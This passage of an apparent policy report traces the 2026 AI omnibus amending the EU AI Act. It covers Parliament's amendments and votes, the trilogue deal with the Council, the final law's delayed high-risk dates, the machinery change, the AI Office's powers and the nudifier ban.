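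The AI Office would supervise systems built on a general-purpose model even if the model and the system came from different companies in the same corporate group. Without this addition, a group could have avoided the office's supervision by dividing the work between two subsidiaries. Parliament also removed the office's exclusive powers. Authorities in the country where a very large platform has its main establishment could act against AI on that platform if the Commission had not opened a case.

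### AI in medical devices, machinery and other products

Two amendments would have reduced the number of products directly regulated by the AI Act. The first narrowed the definition of a safety component in Article 6(1). An AI component would be high-risk only if the product or the AI system needed it to comply with EU safety requirements. Features for convenience, efficiency or better performance would not count unless their failure would directly create a risk to health or safety. For example, the definition would still cover lift software that stops the doors closing on a passenger, but probably not software that shortens waiting times. Kokalari argued in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

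In the second amendment, the largest change in the report, Parliament deleted Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and moved everything in it to Section B. The annex divides product safety laws between these two lists. Section A covers medical devices, machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and several other product groups, whose makers must meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and their own sector's rules. Section B covers mainly transport, including cars, trains and aircraft. AI requirements reach those products only when the EU writes them into the sector's own laws, as DIGITALEUROPE (2026) explained in a paper of 31 March.

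Under the 2024 Act, the maker of software that looks for tumours in hospital scans must comply with both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act, and an outside body checks the software against both. Under Parliament's text, the maker would have to comply only with the Medical Devices Regulation. A new paragraph in Article 5 of that regulation would add the "relevant" AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, to medical device law. The Commission could adapt medical device law further but not go beyond what the AI Act requires.

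The core requirements for the software would therefore still apply. However, Parliament transferred only the requirements for the system itself, not the AI Act's separate duties for the companies and organisations involved. The AI Act would no longer require a hospital that used the software to assign trained staff to oversee it.

Industry had campaigned for this kind of relief. On 12 March, the day after the compromise, business associations wrote to MEPs and the Council in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They feared that the fast negotiations would leave manufacturers' practical problems unsolved. In the web version of the letter (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026), they complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" for makers of machinery, medical technology and radio equipment. They also cited an estimate that complying with regulation costs companies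 in the EU around €500 billion a year. That figure covers regulation in general, so it is a poor measure of what this overlap costs.

Consumer and medical organisations objected. On the day of the plenary vote, BEUC warned that AI-specific risks in toys, smartwatches and medical devices would go unaddressed (BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026)). BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) added that sectoral laws were "ill-equipped" for these risks and that patients would lose protection no sectoral law could yet provide. In an open letter of 8 April, the signatories asked legislators to keep Section A. The hospital federation HOPE (2026) and the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME's *Open joint letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)) both published the letter.

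BEUC's warning was too strong, because Parliament had made the AI Act's main technical requirements part of each product law. DIGITALEUROPE insisted that it was not asking for deregulation, yet Parliament announced that obligations could be "less stringent" for these products. The more convincing objection is that the separate authorities for a dozen product regimes could interpret the "relevant" requirements differently.

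In its opinion of 24 February, the legal affairs committee had proposed a narrower option: moving only the Machinery Regulation, because that law already contained many of the AI Act's safety requirements for self-learning machines. The joint report gave only a general argument about overlap for moving all the other laws. It also deleted the Commission's milder remedy, which would have let testing bodies apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law.

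### The nudifier ban

The demand for a ban followed a scandal in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Users had prompted it to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The AI Act's existing bans did not clearly cover such tools. Parliament's culture committee pointed out this uncertainty in its opinion of 6 March and criticised the Commission for missing a deadline to review the list of banned practices. The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs then added a ban to the compromise. The Council was also planning to add one.

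Parliament's version would add a point to Article 5(1) prohibiting selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic images or videos to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. It would not cover sound recordings, which the culture committee had wanted to include. The plenary rejected a proposal by Patriots for Europe for a separate ban on AI systems that manipulate child sexual abuse material.

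The ban exempted providers and deployers with "effective safety measures" that prevent such images and guard continuously against misuse. Without this exemption, almost any general image generator might be illegal, because a determined user can sometimes get around its safeguards. The ban would clearly cover an app sold for undressing people in photographs, but it would not cover a general image generator that reliably refuses such requests.

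Cases between these two are harder to judge because Parliament did not define "effective", leaving it unclear how often a system's safeguards could fail before its provider lost the exemption. The continuous duty to guard against misuse would at least have barred a company from installing a filter at launch and then ignoring reports that users had found a way around it.

### How the groups voted

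The committee report won support from almost the entire political spectrum. The table counts the votes in the roll call of 18 March.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| S&D | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew Europe | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Patriots for Europe | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 5 | 0 | 0 |
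| The Left | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 1 | 1 | 1 |

McNamara was pleased that the compromise was acceptable to "at least the centrist parties", and said citizens expected the nudifier ban. Parliament's roll call does not include members' reasons, but The Left's plenary amendments on marking, sensitive data and the exemption for existing systems indicate that it considered the safeguards too weak.

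Three S&D members abstained, Birgit Sippel, Katarina Barley and Cecilia Strada. Sippel had signed the November letter opposing any delay and later criticised the rule that lets providers classify their own systems. The report kept both the delay and that rule but restored the registration duty she had defended, which may explain why she abstained rather than voting against it.

Most Greens, including Cavazzini and van Sparrentak, voted in favour, although the group had also opposed a delay. They may have done so because the report restored registration and because its fixed dates addressed their complaint that a delay would reward those who had slowed down the standards. But the original dates would have stayed in force if the bill had failed, so their votes also show that they had come to accept a delay.

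The plenary voted separately on some of the disputed amendments, and the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) lists the totals. MEPs voted 548 to 74 to delete Section A. The amendment blocking the Commission's change to Article 6(4), which was part of its plan to end the registration duty, passed by 444 votes to 176. No other committee amendment put to a separate roll call drew as many votes against. After adopting the full text, the plenary sent the bill back to the two committees so that negotiations with the Council could begin.

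## The deal with the Council and the law as it stands

Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. It contains the fixed dates, the registration duty and the nudifier ban that Parliament wanted. In return, Parliament gave up most of its plan to regulate AI in medical devices, toys and other products through their own safety laws, and the final law makes that change only for machinery.

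### The Council's mandate

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, five days before the vote in IMCO and LIBE. The position broadly followed the Commission's proposal, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. By the time the trilogues began, all three institutions had accepted 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates for the high-risk rules.

The negotiators worked from a four-column document, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which shows the three opening positions next to the draft agreement. The table compares those positions with the published law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

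| Point | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | After a readiness decision, at the latest on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates | Same fixed dates |
| Registration duty | Abolished | Kept, with shorter entries | Kept, with shorter entries | Kept, with shorter entries |
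| AI literacy | Authorities encourage companies to act | Companies must support its improvement | Authorities encourage companies to act | Companies must support its development |
| Sensitive data for work on bias | Where necessary | Where strictly necessary for providers of high-risk systems, where necessary for others | Where strictly necessary | Where strictly necessary |
| Marking by existing generative AI systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
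| AI Office | Sole supervisor of some systems | Supervisor without exclusive powers | Sole supervisor, with more exceptions | Sole supervisor, with more exceptions |
| Product law | All products stay under the AI Act | AI requirements apply through product laws | All products stay under the AI Act | Only machinery moves |
| Nudifier ban | None | Images and videos | Images, videos and sound, plus child sexual abuse material | Images, videos and sound, plus child sexual abuse material |

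Like Parliament, the Council had refused to abolish the registration duty and had proposed deleting the same two items from each entry. The campaigners' main demand was therefore safe before the trilogues started.

The Council was stricter than Parliament on sensitive data, and the final law applies its "strictly necessary" test to every company. An employer that checks a hiring tool for ethnic bias must now meet the same standard as the tool's developer. The data protection authorities had recommended this in January. The final law also limits the use of sensitive data to cases of harmful or discriminatory bias, as they had asked.

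### The failed round of 28 April

The Cypriot government, which chaired the Council until the end of June, wanted an agreed text in May, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Technical talks started around the end of March. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that many people expected the political trilogue of 28 April to be the final one. It ran for 12 hours and ended the next morning without a deal, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

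The main dispute was over Parliament's plan to leave AI in regulated products to each sector's safety rules. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Council had "limited enthusiasm" for such a broad exemption. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, observers saw this reluctance as an attempt to keep a single set of AI rules for all sectors. The news service Table.Media reported that the two sides also disagreed on details of the nudifier ban, and that Parliament criticised the Council as unwilling to compromise.

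Some of Parliament's negotiators were less committed to the product change than others. McNamara agreed with removing duplicate duties but warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations had raised the same concern.

The approaching 2 August deadline also weakened Parliament's position, because holding out for the product change risked losing the delay that most MEPs had voted for in March. The negotiators met again the following week and reached a provisional agreement in the early hours of 7 May.

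### Machinery and other products

The compromise on products closely resembles the option Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed in February. The Machinery Regulation moves from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so machine makers will meet AI requirements through machinery law instead of directly under the AI Act. The other eleven laws in Section A stay there.

The Commission must add the AI requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight, as well as the provider's duties to manage quality, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

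This covers more than Parliament's version, which would have transferred only the requirements for the system itself, but is weaker because it depends on the Commission acting in time. Parliament's text would have made those requirements part of each product law at once. If the Commission is late, machine makers will be outside most of the AI Act without equivalent rules in their own sector. Either way, the AI Act's duties for deployers will not apply to machinery, so a factory that buys an AI-controlled press will not have to follow the Act's rules on human oversight by trained staff.

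Makers of medical devices gained much less. From August 2028, software that looks for tumours in hospital scans must still comply with the AI Act as well as the Medical Devices Regulation. However, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that identify where the two laws overlap. It may limit an AI Act duty only if the Medical Devices Regulation gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For example, it could decide that a manufacturer's existing risk management covers part of what the AI Act requires.

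This power covers the requirements for high-risk systems and most duties of the companies that make and sell them, but not the duties of deployers, so the hospital will still have to assign trained staff to oversee the software. Parliament's text would have removed that duty.

All the remaining product groups benefit from some smaller changes:

- A testing body can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for a joint procedure.
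- Testing bodies already approved under a product law can assess AI systems under certain conditions, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This reduces the risk that a manufacturer finds no assessor.
- The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of checks.

Parliament also largely secured its narrower definition of a safety component. The negotiators added that a product is not high-risk merely because it needs an outside check for radio interference or another risk unrelated to health and safety. This helps some makers of radio equipment.

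### The AI Office and suppliers of AI models

Parliament lost the argument over the AI Office's exclusive powers. The office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. In the first category, national authorities remain responsible for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

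Parliament had wanted the authority in a platform's home country to be able to act itself, but under the final law it can only ask the AI Office to investigate. It must give well-founded reasons, and the office must reply within four months. If an Irish authority suspected that a chatbot built into a Dublin-based platform broke the AI Act, it could send its evidence to the AI Office but could not open its own case. This avoids conflicting decisions, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on the office's staff and priorities. Parliament secured a clause giving the office "adequate resources", but the clause leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

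The deal kept Parliament's requirement that providers of general-purpose AI models help companies that build on them, but changed its form. The supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system that uses it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. A supplier that breaks this duty can be fined. A small firm that builds an exam-scoring tool on a large language model therefore has a legal basis for demanding information, but it must negotiate the details with a much larger company.

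### The nudifier ban in its final form

The final ban is broader than Parliament's version. It covers sound recordings, which Parliament's culture committee had wanted to include. It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, although in March MEPs had rejected a proposal from Patriots for Europe for a separate ban on them. Both additions were in the Council's mandate. A person's consent must now be explicit, informed and specific to the images or recordings in question.

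A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if a system it markets can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. Unlike Parliament's text, the final law includes some guidance on this standard. Under a recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include filters, training a model to refuse requests, and systems for reporting abuse.

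This is more workable than Parliament's wording because it gives regulators something to measure a provider against. The law still doesn't say how much of a reduction is sufficient, though a company whose image generator produces a forbidden picture once in a million attempts will probably be safe.

Deployers break the ban only if they produce a prohibited image on purpose. For example, someone who uses a general image generator to undress a colleague in a photograph breaks it even if the provider's safeguards were adequate. The ban does not apply to cartoons, or to edits that do not make an existing image more revealing, such as a change of brightness.

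The Council had wanted the ban to start on 2 February 2027. Parliament's text set no separate start date, so its ban would have applied as soon as the omnibus took effect. The two institutions agreed on 2 December 2026.

### The June votes

The IMCO and LIBE committees approved the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The Council had promised in a letter of 13 May to accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The plenary adopted it unchanged on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

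| Plenary vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Final text, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Support fell by 146 votes but opposition rose by only 12, so most of the lost support turned into abstentions, which could not stop the delay. The 174 abstentions almost certainly came from several groups, because only the EPP has that many members and its rapporteur was defending the deal.

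The most likely cause is the compromise on products. In March, 548 MEPs voted to delete Section A, but the final law removed only one of its twelve entries. The ECR and Patriots for Europe had particular reason to be disappointed, because they had also failed to get a longer delay for Annex III systems. The committee votes fit this explanation. Between March and June, votes against fell from 9 to 4 while abstentions rose from 8 to 15. Most of the March opponents were from The Left, which had less to object to once most products stayed under the AI Act. These totals are only indirect evidence, and some MEPs may have abstained because they still considered the safeguards too weak.

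The Council approved the regulation on 29 June. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

### Judgements on the final law

The two rapporteurs described the law differently. According to the European Parliament, Kokalari told the plenary that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and presented the law as cutting red tape for entrepreneurs and engineers. McNamara said the law extended some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He called the machinery change limited and was proud that Parliament had fought for the nudifier ban.

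McNamara's description is closer to the text than Kokalari's phrase, which fits only the high-risk rules. The bans, the duties for general-purpose models and most transparency rules kept their original timetable, so the Act as a whole did not pause.

The law firm Linklaters, which advises businesses, thought the Commission had proposed only modest simplifications and the trilogues had "watered down" even those. Its *Omnibus agreement* nevertheless welcomed the delay and the machinery change. The registration duty and AI literacy support Linklaters' criticism of the trilogues, since companies kept duties the Commission had wanted to remove. The criticism fits product law less well, because the Commission had not proposed the machinery change.

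Digital rights groups got less than they wanted but more than the Commission had proposed. EDRi had asked legislators to reject the bill or at least keep registration, and they kept registration. BEUC and the medical organisations that wanted to keep Section A succeeded for everything except machinery.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that the omnibus gave people more time without repairing the Act. This is largely right for Annex III systems. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will face almost the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. The new law does fix some other parts of the Act, notably the definition of a safety component and the approval of testing bodies. Whether the extra time was useful depends mainly on the standards.

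### Which rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act's main provisions now start as follows.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans and the original AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | Softer AI literacy duty and wider exception for sensitive data |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including marking by new generative AI systems |
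| 2 December 2026 | Marking by older generative AI systems, and the nudifier ban |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems, and AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems meant for public authorities |

The nudifier ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as has the marking duty for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Only those systems had the extra four months to comply with the marking duty. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explained in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the other transparency duties were not delayed. Companies that offer chatbots or publish deepfakes have had to meet those duties since August.

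The registration duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because it depends on the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which the omnibus postponed. Until then, a journalist cannot expect to find a full list of companies that claim the exemption.

The final law also keeps the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin. The exemption has no end date for systems sold to private customers.

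### Standards and guidance

The late standards were the main reason for the delay, but the new law sets no deadline for them. In July 2026, its recitals still listed the "delayed availability of standards" among the obstacles to applying the high-risk rules. Parliament's request for timely support measures remained in a recital.

The European Union added a requirement that the Commission request, "without undue delay", further standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. These standards are to build on the AI Act standards, so any further delay to the AI Act standards could also delay the new ones.

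Even if the Commission meets every deadline, companies will get some help with compliance only months before the rules apply. The guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for Annex III systems. The delegated acts on overlapping product rules are due by 2 August 2027, but Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this to six. A maker of medical software might therefore not know which duties the Commission has limited until February 2028, six months before it must comply. Parliament had rejected the readiness decision partly because it could have left companies with equally short notice.

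### The data omnibus

The May agreement did not cover the data omnibus. LIBE and the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy lead Parliament's work on that bill, and Marina Kaljurand of S&D is one of the rapporteurs. When the plenary adopted the AI omnibus in June 2026, Parliament was still working on the data omnibus and on the separate proposal for European Business Wallets.

The AI omnibus settled only part of the dispute over sensitive data, because its exception covers only work on bias. The data omnibus would create an exception for AI in general, so Kaljurand's objection to special treatment for AI applies more strongly to it.

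The definition of personal data is also in dispute. These questions affect far more companies than the high-risk rules do. Legislators face no deadline like the one on 2 August, which gave Parliament and the Council a strong reason to compromise on the AI omnibus.
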